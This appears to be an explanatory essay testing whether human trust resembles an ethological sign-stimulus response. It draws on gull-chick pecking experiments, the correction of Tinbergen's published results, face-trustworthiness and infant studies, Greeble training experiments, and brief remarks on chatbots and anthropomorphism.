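# Whether human trust works like a fixed sign-stimulus response

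## What a fixed trust response would be

In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the study of animal behaviour (ethology), began to show that some animals respond to a few simple cues and ignore nearly everything else. An exaggerated artificial cue often works better than the natural one. Several writers have since applied this finding to people, and some now apply it to trust. On their account, a fluent, friendly manner triggers trust much as the sight of a stray egg makes a goose retrieve it, so an AI system that can produce that manner can trigger trust on demand. Other researchers hold that people check what they hear. Who is right depends partly on what a fixed response is and partly on which meaning of "trust" is intended.

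### The ethologists' terms

Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, used *sign stimulus* for the part of a situation that sets off an unlearned response. His main example is the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males turn red underneath in spring and defend a territory. Territory-holding males attacked models with a red belly much more intensely than models without one, and the accuracy of the fish shape hardly mattered. Red on the back had far less effect than red on the belly, so the cue depends on the position of the red as well as the colour. Many writers use *releaser* as a synonym for sign stimulus. Lorenz kept the word for structures and movements that evolved solely to send such signals to members of the same species, and by that definition an egg is not a releaser.

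Because each response had its own cues, Tinbergen inferred that each depended on its own mechanism in the central nervous system, the *innate releasing mechanism*. Ronacher (2019) recounts in *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns* that Lorenz had earlier pictured this mechanism as a neural filter that picks a few relevant stimuli out of many sensory messages.

A sign stimulus triggers a *fixed action pattern*, a stereotyped behaviour that is typical of the species and runs to completion once it starts. A goose that sees an egg outside its nest will roll it back with its bill, and if someone takes the egg away halfway through, the goose finishes the movement without it. Macmillan's biology textbook describes this case and adds that a soccer ball draws a stronger response than an egg does. The ball is a *supernormal stimulus*, an artificial cue that draws a stronger response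 than the natural cue the response evolved for.

Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, studied the same preference in gulls on the Dutch island of Terschelling, using about two hundred dummy eggs. According to *Baerends' eggs*, from the University of Groningen's museum, the birds did not retrieve flat and square dummies but went to great lengths to retrieve a big one with rounded corners. The museum's claim that the gulls were indifferent to colour is too simple. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist cite later choice tests by Baerends and a colleague in which herring gulls consistently preferred the lighter of two grey dummies. Pure white was the only exception.

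Biologists have since become more careful with these terms. "Fixed action pattern" has fallen into disuse because innate behaviours generally show considerable plasticity, according to *Rescheduling Behavioral Subunits of a Fixed Action Pattern by Genetic Manipulation*, a study of insect moulting. Moulting is one of the sequences that still fits the term. Some researchers now prefer "modal action pattern", which *Information Theory Opens New Dimensions in Experimental Studies of Animal Behaviour* defines as allowing for variation between individuals. Ronacher writes that interest in releasing mechanisms peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s. It then faded for vertebrates, he thinks probably because researchers had trouble telling innate components from learned ones. Applying the theory to human trust therefore extends an idea that specialists use confidently for crickets but already much less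 so for birds.

### From eggs to people

In the 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli*, Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, applies the idea to humans. Barrett argues that human instincts for food, sex and the defence of territory evolved for life on the savannah and have had no time to adjust to manufactured exaggerations such as junk food, pornography, and television with its steady supply of laughter and smiling faces. In Barrett's view, these control people's behaviour as powerfully as a plaster egg controls a bird's. Most of the examples involve appetites, though, and a craving for sugar does not require believing anyone, so they do not show whether trust works the same way.

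In 2025, Punya Mishra, an education scholar at Arizona State University, described chatbots as perhaps the most sophisticated supernormal stimulus so far. He holds that belief is automatic while disbelief takes effort, and that people keep responding socially to a chatbot even when they know what it is. He is most concerned about chatbots that act as companions.

By contrast, *Epistemic Vigilance*, by Sperber, Clément, Hugo Mercier and colleagues (2010), claims that people have a set of cognitive mechanisms aimed at the risk of being misinformed. People use these mechanisms to assess sources and claims before accepting what others tell them, which the paper calls *epistemic vigilance*. The argument is evolutionary. A speaker's interests rarely match a listener's exactly, and speakers often gain by misleading. If listeners could not tell good information from bad, they would stop benefiting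 from communication. Because people still communicate constantly, the paper argues, they must be calibrating their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average.

People can be vigilant without being suspicious by nature. Sperber and colleagues treat vigilance as the opposite of blind trust and compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians walk within inches of strangers without worry while tracking where others are heading, mostly without noticing that they do it. They pay closer attention when someone approaches who isn't looking where they're going or seems aggressive.

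The evolutionary argument concerns only what benefits listeners on average. The stickleback's rule about red bellies also works on average, but it fails when an experimenter presents a painted model. A listener's habits could likewise have worked well as long as all speakers were human and still do badly with a new kind of speaker. So the argument gives a reason to expect some vigilance, but experiments are needed to find out how flexible that vigilance is.

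### Impression, belief and reliance

The two camps are also partly talking about different things. *Impression* is how trustworthy a source seems. *Belief* is whether a person accepts a particular claim. *Reliance* is whether the person acts on that claim when something is at risk.

Sperber and colleagues give an example in which the impression of a speaker stays the same but acceptance of her claim changes. You might trust Joan about Japanese prints in general, but trust her less when she is selling one. She seems as knowledgeable and pleasant as before, but you no longer accept her claim about this particular print. They add that fitting trust to the topic and the occasion takes mental effort, which people are often willing to make, though they also commonly rely on a general impression of competence and goodwill. An impression can therefore replace an assessment of the claim, but how often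 it does so needs to be measured.

Belief and reliance can each occur without the other. A patient can believe the doctor and still not take the tablets. A lost driver can follow a stranger's directions while doubting them, because there is nobody else to ask. An experiment on how quickly people judge a face therefore does not show whether they would lend that person money. Similarly, a record that somebody wired money to a stranger does not show whether they were persuaded by a kind voice or a forged document, or acted only out of fear.

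Research on AI often treats these as the same thing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of what can go wrong when people treat language models as human, gives reliance as its example of trust. It cites a more careful, preregistered study in which Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were also more likely to accept its advice. This links the impression to something close to reliance but, as the overview concedes, does not establish that the impression led people to accept the advice. People who had already found the advice useful may have come to think better of the system. The link also looks unreliable when the design of a system is changed. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that humanlike design led people to see an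 AI system as more human, while the effects on engagement and trust diverged.

### Five tests

Trust would have to pass five tests to count as a fixed response in the ethologists' sense. Each test applies to the three separately, because impression might pass a test that reliance fails.

| Test | Counts for a fixed response | Counts against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearned | People respond at the first encounter, with no chance to have learned the cue | The response varies with upbringing, culture or training |
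| Narrow in its cues | One or two features carry the response and the rest make no difference | People weigh many features, and weigh them differently by topic and situation |
| Sealed off from other knowledge | People respond just as strongly when they know the cue is misleading | A warning, a known motive or a contrary fact weakens the response |
| Unrevised by bad experience | The response keeps its strength after the source has let people down | People trust that source, or that kind of source, less the next time |
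| Stronger when the cue is exaggerated | A cue beyond the natural range beats the best natural one | The response levels off or drops at the extreme |

Tinbergen's evidence that the stickleback's responses are unlearned came from a male raised alone. Though it had never seen another stickleback, it responded to the red belly and the threat posture as other males did. A similar separation occurs naturally in temperate climates, where, as Ronacher points out, young grasshoppers and crickets never overlap with their parents' generation and so cannot have learned the species' song from it. Nobody can raise a child in isolation to see whom it trusts, so the evidence for people has to come from infants and from comparisons between cultures, and neither rules out learning as cleanly.

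A judgement can take a tenth of a second and resist suppression without being innate. Literate adults cannot look at a word in their own language without reading it, yet they had to learn to read. The word "innate" is also ambiguous. According to *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context*, biologists have used it to mean independent of experience, stereotyped, or shared between related species. In *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?*, Verplanck (1955) went through the usual criteria for innateness and found learned behaviour that met nearly all of them, including stereotypy, universality and resistance to change. The only exception was performance at the first opportunity with no possibility of earlier learning, which requires the experimenter to prove a negative.

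Verplanck's own example is also a stickleback. Experimenters repeatedly showed a male a female confined in a glass test tube, then showed him the tube empty. As often as not he danced his zigzag courtship dance at the tube, and if the experimenter moved it along behind him, he led it to the nest. The dance was as stereotyped as ever, but the male had learned the cue. Verplanck concluded that no meaningful line divides innate from learned behaviour. That seems too strong, since the grasshoppers come close to meeting even his last criterion. But his warning about stereotyped behaviour still holds, and it applies to anything that psychologists call automatic. In the case of AI, a learned habit that ignored warnings and survived bad experience would be about as easy to exploit as an instinct. The main practical difference is that teaching might undo it.

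Narrowness is easier to establish. Tinbergen and a colleague found that ten-day-old thrush nestlings would gape for food at any moving object at least three millimetres across, provided it was above eye level. A response can pass this test and still vary in strength, because most responses of this kind come in degrees and cues add up. Male grayling butterflies rarely chase a pale model that glides past, but they chase it more often if an experimenter darkens it or makes it flutter. If people trust a speaker more when several good signs are present, that is consistent with a fixed response, but it is not consistent with one if the weight they give those signs changes when Joan has a print to sell.

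A response can be narrow because the animal lacks the relevant information, or because information the animal has does not affect the response. Only in the second case is the response sealed off from that information. Lorenz found that a mother hen does nothing while her chick struggles in plain view under a glass dome, yet runs at once to a distress call from behind a screen. Male shell parakeets attack females when an experimenter paints their cere, the bare patch above the bill, the blue of a male's, but a bird recognises its own painted mate as soon as it hears the mate's voice. To test whether information changes people's responses, researchers tell them that a computer generated the face, or that the adviser earns a commission, and measure how much the response shrinks. The size of the drop matters because a response can be said to have "survived" the warning whether it falls by a tenth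 or by nine tenths.

Experience, though not always bad experience, often changes how animals respond to a stimulus. A male cichlid fish reared alone would court a silvery ball, while males reared normally never courted any model, however lifelike. The isolated male's fighting response had the same triggers as that of other males, so experience had changed courtship in this species but not fighting. Birds that host cuckoos also adjust their responses. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* reports a field experiment with foreign eggs in the nests of grey bushchats. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on alarm calls from an individual that has raised false alarms, although Sperber and colleagues suspect that the monkeys simply come to treat those calls as noise. People who never find out that someone deceived them have had no bad experience to learn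 from, so their continued trust is not evidence of a fixed response.

A stronger response to an exaggerated stimulus is the most striking finding in the animal work, but it is poor evidence that the response is unlearned. An animal trained to respond to one stimulus and not to a similar one will respond most strongly to a stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one even more than the rewarded one does. Psychologists call this peak shift, and *Odour generalisation and detection dog training* describes it as an ordinary result of discrimination training. Zebra finches show it in courtship. They learn early in life to tell the sexes apart by their parents' appearance, and males later prefer a beak colour that differs from their father's even more than their mother's does.

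A short derivation from Ghirlanda and Enquist shows why this should happen. Describe each stimulus by the activity it produces in an animal's receptor cells, as a vector. Let s⁺ be a stimulus the animal responds to and s⁻ one it ignores, and suppose that the response to a new stimulus s rises with

d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

so that overlap with s⁺ raises the response and overlap with s⁻ lowers it. Now move in a straight line from s⁻ (x = 0) through s⁺ (x = 1) and out the other side. Along that line

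d = ‖s⁺ − s⁻‖² x + constant

The factor in front of x is positive, so the response keeps rising beyond s⁺, even for stimuli more extreme than any the animal has met. Brightness and loudness behave roughly like this. Colour does not follow a straight line through the receptors, and the response to it peaks a little past s⁺ and then falls. The derivation holds whether evolution or training set up the original response. In *A century of generalization*, a review of data from insects to humans, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation.

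A stronger cue does not always produce a stronger response. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, the parasitic nestlings' exaggerated calls reduced the care that an uncommon host gave them. An experiment on trust has to include cues exaggerated enough to detect a similar drop.

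## Gull chicks pecking at a red spot

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot on the lower half. A hungry chick pecks at the spot, the parent brings up half-digested food, and the chick eats it. *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication* reports that in the closely related yellow-legged gull, the number of pecks is highly correlated with the rate at which parents feed. Even in Tinbergen's first results, what the chicks had already seen affected what they pecked at, though biology students usually learn that the spot is a simple trigger. Macmillan's textbook section *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment*, for example, calls the spot "necessary" for pecking and says a pencil with a red eraser works better than an accurate model head without the spot.

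### When black beat red

An earlier researcher, Goethe, had shown four newborn chicks two stuffed gull heads, one in natural colours and one with the red spot painted over in yellow. As Tinbergen reported in 1948, the two chicks that came from a nest pecked 66 times at the natural head and 26 times at the painted one. Goethe also saw chicks peck at cherries and red rubber soles. Tinbergen thought the experiment with the heads proved the effect of the spot "beyond doubt". But the experiment left open whether red mattered or whether any dark mark on a yellow bill would do, and he suggested trying other colours and moving the spot.

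Tinbergen's own experiment used cardboard heads whose yellow bills carried patches of various colours in various positions. He published it the same year in a Dutch nature magazine. Later authors often cite it as evidence that chicks prefer red, yet in the original figures the chicks pecked more at the black patch. Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, explain how the reported preference changed from black to red. Tinbergen came to attribute the original result to his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted the figures to allow for this. In later accounts he described an experiment he never ran, in which he showed every model equally often.

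The discrepancy came to light because Tinbergen left his data sheets and models in Leiden when he moved to Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate acquired them and compared the sheets with the published versions. In a separate essay, ten Cate traced how each retelling moved further from the data, including details of when and how Tinbergen did the experiment. He discusses expectancy bias, the tendency of researchers to find what they expect, as a possible reason.

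Students on one of ten Cate's courses then suggested repeating the work. In their first experiment, ten Cate and colleagues used replicas of the original models and, like Tinbergen, showed the red one most often. Red again did not rank first, and the chicks' interest in it declined disproportionately, as Tinbergen had supposed. In the second experiment, they showed all the models equally often. Red moved to the top, and the ranking otherwise stayed the same.

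Tinbergen was right about the birds, although he described an experiment he had not done. For the comparison with trust, why he was right matters more than which colour the chicks preferred. The red cardboard bill never produced any food. After a few extra showings, the chicks pecked at it less than at a black-patched bill that they would otherwise have liked less, so black looked like the natural trigger.

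### Laughing gulls and learned preferences

Adult laughing gulls have no spot on the bill. In June 1959 the zoologist Jack Hailman and his wife took laughing gull chicks from their nests in a North Carolina colony and showed each of them five painted cardboard heads, one minute per head, in random order. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, reported these rates in 1962:

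| What Hailman varied | Mean pecks per minute |
| --- | --- |
| The head (10 chicks) | Standard profile 19.2; irregular "cock's head" 14.2; bill with part of the head 7.4; bill alone 7.1; head without a bill 1.1 |
| The bill (9 chicks) | Pointed tip 26.9; standard profile 26.8; long and thin 20.7; rounded tip 10.1; short 10.0 |
| Detail and species (9 chicks) | Detailed laughing gull 23.3; standard profile 15.2; herring gull 5.9; ring-billed gull 4.3; detailed laughing gull with white "food" in its bill 1.9 |

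The bill was the most important part, but it did not draw the full response by itself. The bill alone and the head alone drew 8.2 pecks between them, less than half of what the two drew together. By contrast, in experiments that Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck published in 1950, neither the presence nor the shape of the head made any difference to herring gull chicks. Those chicks also preferred a long, thin bill to a normal one. The laughing gull chicks did not, although with only nine chicks the gap between 20.7 and 26.8 pecks could easily be chance. The bill holding "food" seemed to frighten them, and they often turned away and tried to hide in a corner of the box.

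These chicks ranged from newly hatched to nearly ready to fly, and most would have had some experience of their parents, so their preference for a laughing gull's head over a herring gull's could have been learned. Hailman recognised this and wanted future comparisons to follow each species through the whole development of the behaviour. He later did this for the laughing gull. According to the summary of *How an Instinct is Learned* (Scientific American, 1969), the instinct is not fully developed at birth, and its normal development is strongly affected by the chick's experience.

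*Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009), a doctoral thesis from Cardiff, reviews evidence that experience changes which models gull chicks prefer. Hailman and later researchers trained laughing gull and American herring gull chicks to prefer a model of another species' head by pairing it with food. A black-headed gull chick raised by kittiwakes had the same preferences as kittiwake chicks by its third day. However, training works only with models that untrained hatchlings already peck at to some extent. Chicks that Hailman kept in the dark also aimed better by the third or fourth day, so some of the change with age is not due to learning.

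Chicks also learn to stop pecking. A red bill is a strong trigger for newly hatched black-headed gulls, but it loses its effect if pecking brings no food. At five or six days old, laughing gull chicks that had regularly seen a model head without getting food pecked at it much less than chicks of the same age that had never seen it. This decline could be *habituation*, in which a response fades because a harmless stimulus keeps appearing, or *conditioned inhibition*, in which the animal learns that the stimulus means no food is coming. Ross-Smith thinks it is hard to tell which. Only conditioned inhibition resembles learning from disappointment, so the overused red model in Leiden suggests but does not prove that chicks revise their response because a cue has failed to bring food. The black-headed gulls are better evidence for that.

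Experience also affects the response to the spot itself. In *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, Velando, Kim and Noguera (2013) swapped young between nests, which let them separate what chicks inherited from what they experienced after hatching. All the chicks pecked more at a dummy with a larger spot. Those raised by a large-spotted foster mother also pecked more in general, which Velando and colleagues attributed to previous experience.

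### The red rod with white bands

Tinbergen and Perdeck's most famous model was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the pointed tip. Herring gull chicks pecked at it more than at a realistic gull head, but Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically. They had also taken the chicks from nests just after the down had dried, by which time some might have seen a parent or been fed.

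Ross-Smith dealt with both problems, using lesser black-backed gulls from Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. Adults of this species have the same yellow bill and red spot. For the main experiments, Ross-Smith hatched eggs in an incubator, so the chicks had never seen an adult, and counted each chick's pecks for thirty seconds, starting with the first peck. Thirty-one chicks averaged 21.7 pecks at the rod and 17.1 at a flat cardboard head in profile. Chicks with no experience of parents therefore do show the effect, but here it amounted to about a quarter more pecks.

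Two further experiments tested the rod's four features individually. In one, 22 chicks saw the cardboard head with a single feature of the rod added. In the other, 22 different chicks saw heads with all but one of the features.

| Feature of the rod | Pecks in 30 seconds when Ross-Smith added only this feature | Pecks in 30 seconds when only this feature was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
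| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *Ordinary cardboard head, for comparison* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *Complete rod, for comparison* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

The white stripes had the largest effect in both experiments, and red came second. In the first experiment, the effects of the separate features nearly added up to the effect of the complete rod. Individually, the four features raised the pecking rate above that for the ordinary head by 6.7, 3.5, 0.6 and 0.1 pecks, a total of 10.9, and the complete rod raised it by 10.5. Ethologists call this *heterogeneous summation*. Hailman's laughing gulls did not show this pattern, because they responded much more to the whole head than to its two parts combined.

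In the table, the ordinary head drew 10.4 pecks in one experiment and 20.1 in the other, although its design was the same. The rod therefore drew about twice as many pecks as the head in the first experiment but only about a tenth more in the second, which was not a detectable difference. The species, rod and experimenter were the same in both. Ross-Smith's explanation is that chicks in the second experiment kept seeing very attractive models, which raised their pecking at everything. The two groups also saw the models on different dates, so other conditions may have contributed. Whatever the cause, the statement that the rod draws more pecks than a head omits how much the size of the difference varied.

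Exaggeration also had its limits. When Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the rod, pecking peaked at about 18.6 for diameters of 3 and 4.5 millimetres and fell to 13.3 at 1 millimetre and 15.7 at 12. (These chicks came from nests and had some experience of their parents.)

### Why a rod should work at all

Tinbergen and Perdeck proposed that a newly hatched chick, crouching in the nest, first sees its parent's bill from below. From there the bill looks narrow and the spot looks like a long red streak, so a thin red rod would exaggerate what the chick is adapted to look for. Hailman liked the idea because a gull's bill is flattened from side to side. If it were right, a cardboard head painted as seen from below should draw more pecks than one in profile. Ross-Smith included such a model in the experiment with 31 chicks, and it drew 16.2 pecks against 17.1 for the profile. The chicks did aim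 better at it, with 11 per cent of pecks missing the spot compared with 19 per cent for the profile. The view from below may help a chick direct its pecks, but it does not explain why the rod draws so many.

The proposal has other difficulties. Chicks of several species whose parents have no red spot also respond unusually strongly to such models. Tinbergen and Perdeck meant their explanation to apply only to the very first feeding, yet the rod's advantage grew with age over the chicks' first two days. The proposal also does not account for the white stripes, which Tinbergen and Perdeck thought only added contrast.

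Another ethologist, Cullen, suggested that chicks just prefer the colour of their parents' bill. That could explain the red but again not the stripes, which no gull has. The stripes are also hard to reconcile with Ghirlanda and Enquist's account, in which a supernormal stimulus exaggerates a feature of a familiar one. A redder or longer bill does that, but it is harder to say what natural feature three white rings exaggerate.

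A third possibility is that the rod looks like food. Adult gulls with young chicks switch to worms, small fish and other soft prey, which can be thin, reddish and ringed. Ross-Smith found some support for this when chicks given a choice of food items picked ones that shared the rod's stripes, colour or thinness. Two earlier researchers had noticed that ring-billed gull chicks called out when they saw model heads but pecked at rods in near silence, which suggested that they took the rods for food. If so, the best-known supernormal stimulus resembles food rather than an exaggerated parent, and chicks peck at the rod and the parent for different reasons, a difference that peck counts do not show.

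Finally, the preference may have no function and be an accident of how the chick's nervous system works. Ross-Smith could not rule this out. In *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks* (1970), Delius and Thompson found that chicks also prefer red when they are not begging. They let chicks, nearly all of them herring gulls, walk towards one of two lit panels, with no bill or food in sight. The chicks chose red over green in 49 of 64 trials, and changing the brightness of the red made little difference. Against white light they chose red only half the time. A gull's eye is most sensitive to green, so something between the eye and the behaviour must favour red, much as Lorenz's idea of a neural filter would suggest. But a filter that also affects where a chick walks is not specific to begging. Delius and Thompson believed that the colour preferences must be adaptive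 somehow but said that their function was not obvious.

### The chick and the five tests

Gull chicks hatched in an incubator peck at a cardboard head within hours, without having seen a parent, and they already prefer the striped rod. They have not yet learned what their own parents look like. In one of Ross-Smith's experiments, twenty chicks taken from nests pecked about equally at a dead gull's head, a painted foam cast and a piece of flat cardboard. But the heavier chicks, which were probably older, pecked more at the real head and less at the cardboard. A judgement can evidently begin as an unlearned response and become more discriminating within a day or two.

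The response is narrow in that chicks ignore a great deal. They treat cardboard like a real head, and for herring gulls the rest of the head seems not to matter. But the response doesn't require the red spot, which textbooks describe as the necessary trigger. Ross-Smith removed the spot from a model, moved it to the corner of the mouth and swapped it with the red of the gape, and none of these changes made a significant difference to the pecking of nine newly hatched chicks. The sample was too small to reveal a modest effect, but the chicks still pecked without the spot, and the rod experiments show that several features contribute at once. Ross-Smith concludes that chicks start out flexible, which would help a chick whose parents have small or pale spots.

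Nobody has really run the third test on chicks, because nobody can tell a chick that the head is cardboard. Recently fed chicks peck less, but that is because they are less hungry, not because they know more. Researchers can easily tell people that a cue is fake, so studies of human trust can test the effect of knowledge in a way that the gull studies could not.

The chick fails the fourth test as an example of a fixed response, because its pecking changes after bad experience. Chicks peck less when pecking brings no food, and in Tinbergen's original experiment the decline was large enough to reverse the result. Some of the decline is more general than learning that one particular model gives no food. Ross-Smith's chicks pecked less as a session went on even though they met each model only once, with long breaks in between, and Ross-Smith suspects they were getting used to the whole setting.

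The response to the rod passes the fifth test, within the size limits already described, despite the failure on the fourth. An animal can therefore respond too strongly to an artificial cue and still learn to ignore it. Even if people trusted a friendly voice or a fluent answer more than any ordinary speaker, that alone would not show that they keep trusting it after it has misled them.

Reed warblers are a better example of an animal that does not act on what it can plainly see. Cuckoos lay in their nests, and the warblers often reject an egg that does not match their own. If the cuckoo egg hatches, the chick pushes out the other eggs, and the same warblers feed it until it is several times their size. Ross-Smith describes cuckoo chicks as a natural case of supernormal stimulation, because their large, colourful mouths and intense calls stimulate the foster parents more than the parents'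 own young would, though not every study agrees. The warblers' caution about eggs is little guide to how they treat the chick, which they do not check even though raising it takes a whole season's feeding. People might similarly examine a stranger's claim with care and then keep relying on the stranger long after the evidence suggests they should not.

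## Judging trustworthiness from a face, real or artificial

Of the cues people use to judge a stranger, the face comes closest to a sign stimulus. People form an impression of a face almost at once, they agree with one another to some extent, and babies appear to share their preferences. Software can now produce convincing portraits of people who do not exist, and raters tend to find them slightly more trustworthy than photographs of real people. Researchers can therefore test people's responses to artificial faces, much as Tinbergen tested animals' responses to painted cardboard models.

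### A tenth of a second

In 2006 the psychologists Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of strangers for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds and asked them to judge trustworthiness and other traits. Qi and He report in *Dynamic facial trustworthiness perception in real-time social contexts* (2025) that the judgements correlated highly across the three viewing times, so longer viewing changed them little. A later experiment with more closely spaced viewing times found that judgements of trustworthiness were better than chance after 33 milliseconds.

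People judge trustworthiness from faces without being asked to. In one experiment, researchers showed volunteers six faces a second and varied the faces' apparent trustworthiness once a second. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a response with the same one-second rhythm, even though the volunteers had not been told to judge trustworthiness. Sutherland and Young (2022) discuss this experiment in their review, *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, and conclude that impressions of faces meet several criteria for an automatic process, including speed and spontaneity. Reading also meets these criteria, although it is a learned skill.

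People do agree in their judgments of faces, but it is easy to overstate how much. Hester, Xie and Hehman (2021), in *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, analysed about 2.6 million ratings that 11,481 people in 45 countries gave to 120 photographs of neutral faces. Each participant rated every face twice on one of thirteen traits, such as trustworthy, intelligent or weird, so the researchers could separate a rater's personal taste from inconsistency.

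| Source of the variation in ratings (mean of thirteen traits) | Share |
| --- | --- |
| The rater's general tendency to give high or low ratings | 29.1% |
| The rater's personal response to that particular face | 15.6% |
| The face itself, as raters in general see it | 10.0% |
| Country and region, alone or in combination with the face | 3.2% |
| Everything else, including inconsistency | 42.1% |

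If only a tenth of the variation comes from the face, the usual statement that people agree on who looks trustworthy seems wrong. But it is right about averages. Suppose that n people rate the same set of faces. Their general generosity cancels out when one compares one face with another. Leaving aside the small share for country and region, the part of the difference between average ratings that comes from the faces themselves is

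10.0 / (10.0 + (15.6 + 42.1) / n)

Judgements shared between raters account for 15 per cent of the variation in a single rater's scores and 90 per cent of the variation in the average of fifty. Studies of faces usually report averages over many raters, which emphasize agreement and hide individual differences. A sign stimulus should work on nearly every member of a species, but one person's opinion of a face poorly predicts another's.

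The small share for country and region looks like evidence of a response common to all humans. It could also reflect films and advertising shared across many countries, since most participants were young adults whom research laboratories could recruit.

Judged by how narrow the cues are, impressions of faces look less like a fixed response than the stickleback's attack on a red patch does. Sutherland and Young describe a neural network that used 65 measurements of each photograph to predict more than half of the variation in people's impressions of new photographs. An open smile, feminine features and healthy-looking skin together make a face look trustworthy. But a smile can look confident or appeasing depending on the tilt of the head and the person's gender, so Sutherland and Young expect little from a search for one deciding cue. Impressions can differ as much between two photographs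 of the same person as between photographs of different people. *Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases* (2026) reports that an impression can also shift towards or away from the faces seen before.

### What infants look at

Speed and agreement among adults cannot distinguish an instinct from a well-practised habit, so evidence from babies is important. Jessen and Grossmann reported that seven-month-olds paid more attention to faces that adults find trustworthy than to faces that adults find neutral or untrustworthy. Sakuta and colleagues found the same preference at six to eight months, but only when the faces also looked dominant. Both teams used pictures from a set that Oosterhof and Todorov had made with a computer model that reshapes faces to look more or less trustworthy. Because adults had judged such faces to be free of emotion, Jessen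 and Grossmann concluded that the infants were responding to the lasting structure of the face.

Eggleston, Tsantani and colleagues (2022), in *Preferential looking studies of trustworthiness detection confound structural and expressive cues*, suspected that the faces had passed as neutral only because the adults saw them among clearly happy and angry ones, which could make a faint expression hard to notice. They asked two groups of 100 adults to rate only the faces that the infants had seen, on scales from 0 to 100.

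| Faces | Happiness: trustworthy-looking / untrustworthy-looking | Anger: trustworthy-looking / untrustworthy-looking | Did infants prefer the trustworthy-looking faces? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jessen and Grossmann's | 43 / 9 | 8 / 37 | Yes |
| Sakuta's, dominant | 50 / 12 | 8 / 45 | Yes |
| Sakuta's, submissive | 35 / 16 | 9 / 24 | No |

The infants showed a preference in the two sets of pictures with large differences in expression, and none in the set with smaller differences. That fits a simple liking for happy faces, which infants of this age can already recognise to some degree. But three sets is a small number, and the adults' ratings cannot show what the infants were responding to. Testing that would require showing infants faces that differ in structure but match in expression.

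If the response to smiles were unlearned, a smile might qualify as a releaser in Lorenz's strict sense, because it passes between members of the same species. But a seven-month-old has seen many smiles, often from the people who feed and comfort it, so its response may be learned. Ross-Smith's incubator-hatched gulls, by contrast, had never seen a parent. Looking at a face also doesn't amount to trusting it. Eggleston and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which children began to judge trustworthiness reliably at three to five years and reached the adult pattern between ten and thirteen.

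### Learning to distrust a Greeble

The argument from speed depends on the assumption that learned impressions would be slower. Lee, Flavell and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous first impressions emerge from brief training*, tested this with Greebles, invented objects with a vertical body and four protruding parts that vary roughly as much as faces do. Greeble families differ in body shape, and the two "genders" differ in whether the protruding parts point up or down. The researchers did not tell participants about families or genders. They chose Greebles because adults already have firm ideas about faces, and changing an old idea may work differently from forming a new one.

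In the basic version, each training trial showed two Greebles, one from each of two families, under a sentence about something one of them had done, such as sharing its nuts so that another Greeble would not be hungry, or throwing eggs at another Greeble and upsetting it. Participants guessed which of the two had done it and then saw the right answer. One family did all the kind things and the other did all the unkind ones, and the families swapped roles for half of the participants. Afterwards participants rated Greebles one at a time, half of them familiar from the training and half new members of the same families.

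| Experiment | People | Training trials | Viewing time in the test | Effect, familiar Greebles | Effect, new Greebles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 72 | No limit | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | No limit | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 3 (trustworthiness and competence) | 128 | 72 | No limit | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 40 | 36 | 100 ms | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 5 (trustworthiness and competence) | 128 | 72 | 100 ms | 0.65 | 0.66 |

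The effect in the table is the average gap between ratings of kind and unkind Greebles, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across participants. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large. Thirty-six sentences produced an effect of that size, and participants applied what they had learned to Greebles they had never seen.

In the third and fifth experiments, which were harder, one set of features, such as the family, went with trustworthiness and the other with competence. A competent Greeble might design a better aeroplane, for example, while an incompetent one might read a map upside down. Only half of the 72 trials concerned trustworthiness, but participants learned both patterns. They also rated competent Greebles as somewhat more trustworthy, an effect of about 0.3. Nothing in the training gave them reason to, so they seem to have already associated competence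 with trustworthiness.

In the fourth and fifth experiments, each Greeble appeared for 100 milliseconds before a patch of visual noise covered it, and participants still formed the impressions. A judgement that people can make after a tenth of a second may therefore have been learned within the past hour, so speed alone is no evidence that a response is innate.

A short viewing time limits what people see, but not how long they think about it. Participants rated each Greeble after it had gone, and some may have deliberately applied a rule they had worked out during training. The classic experiments with faces limited viewing time in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but neither kind of experiment shows that people judge without thinking. The training was also much simpler than real life, because a Greeble's family perfectly predicted its behaviour. All the participants lived in the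 United Kingdom, and Lee and colleagues note that people in more interdependent cultures may acquire such impressions differently. They also accept that some responses to human faces could still be innate.

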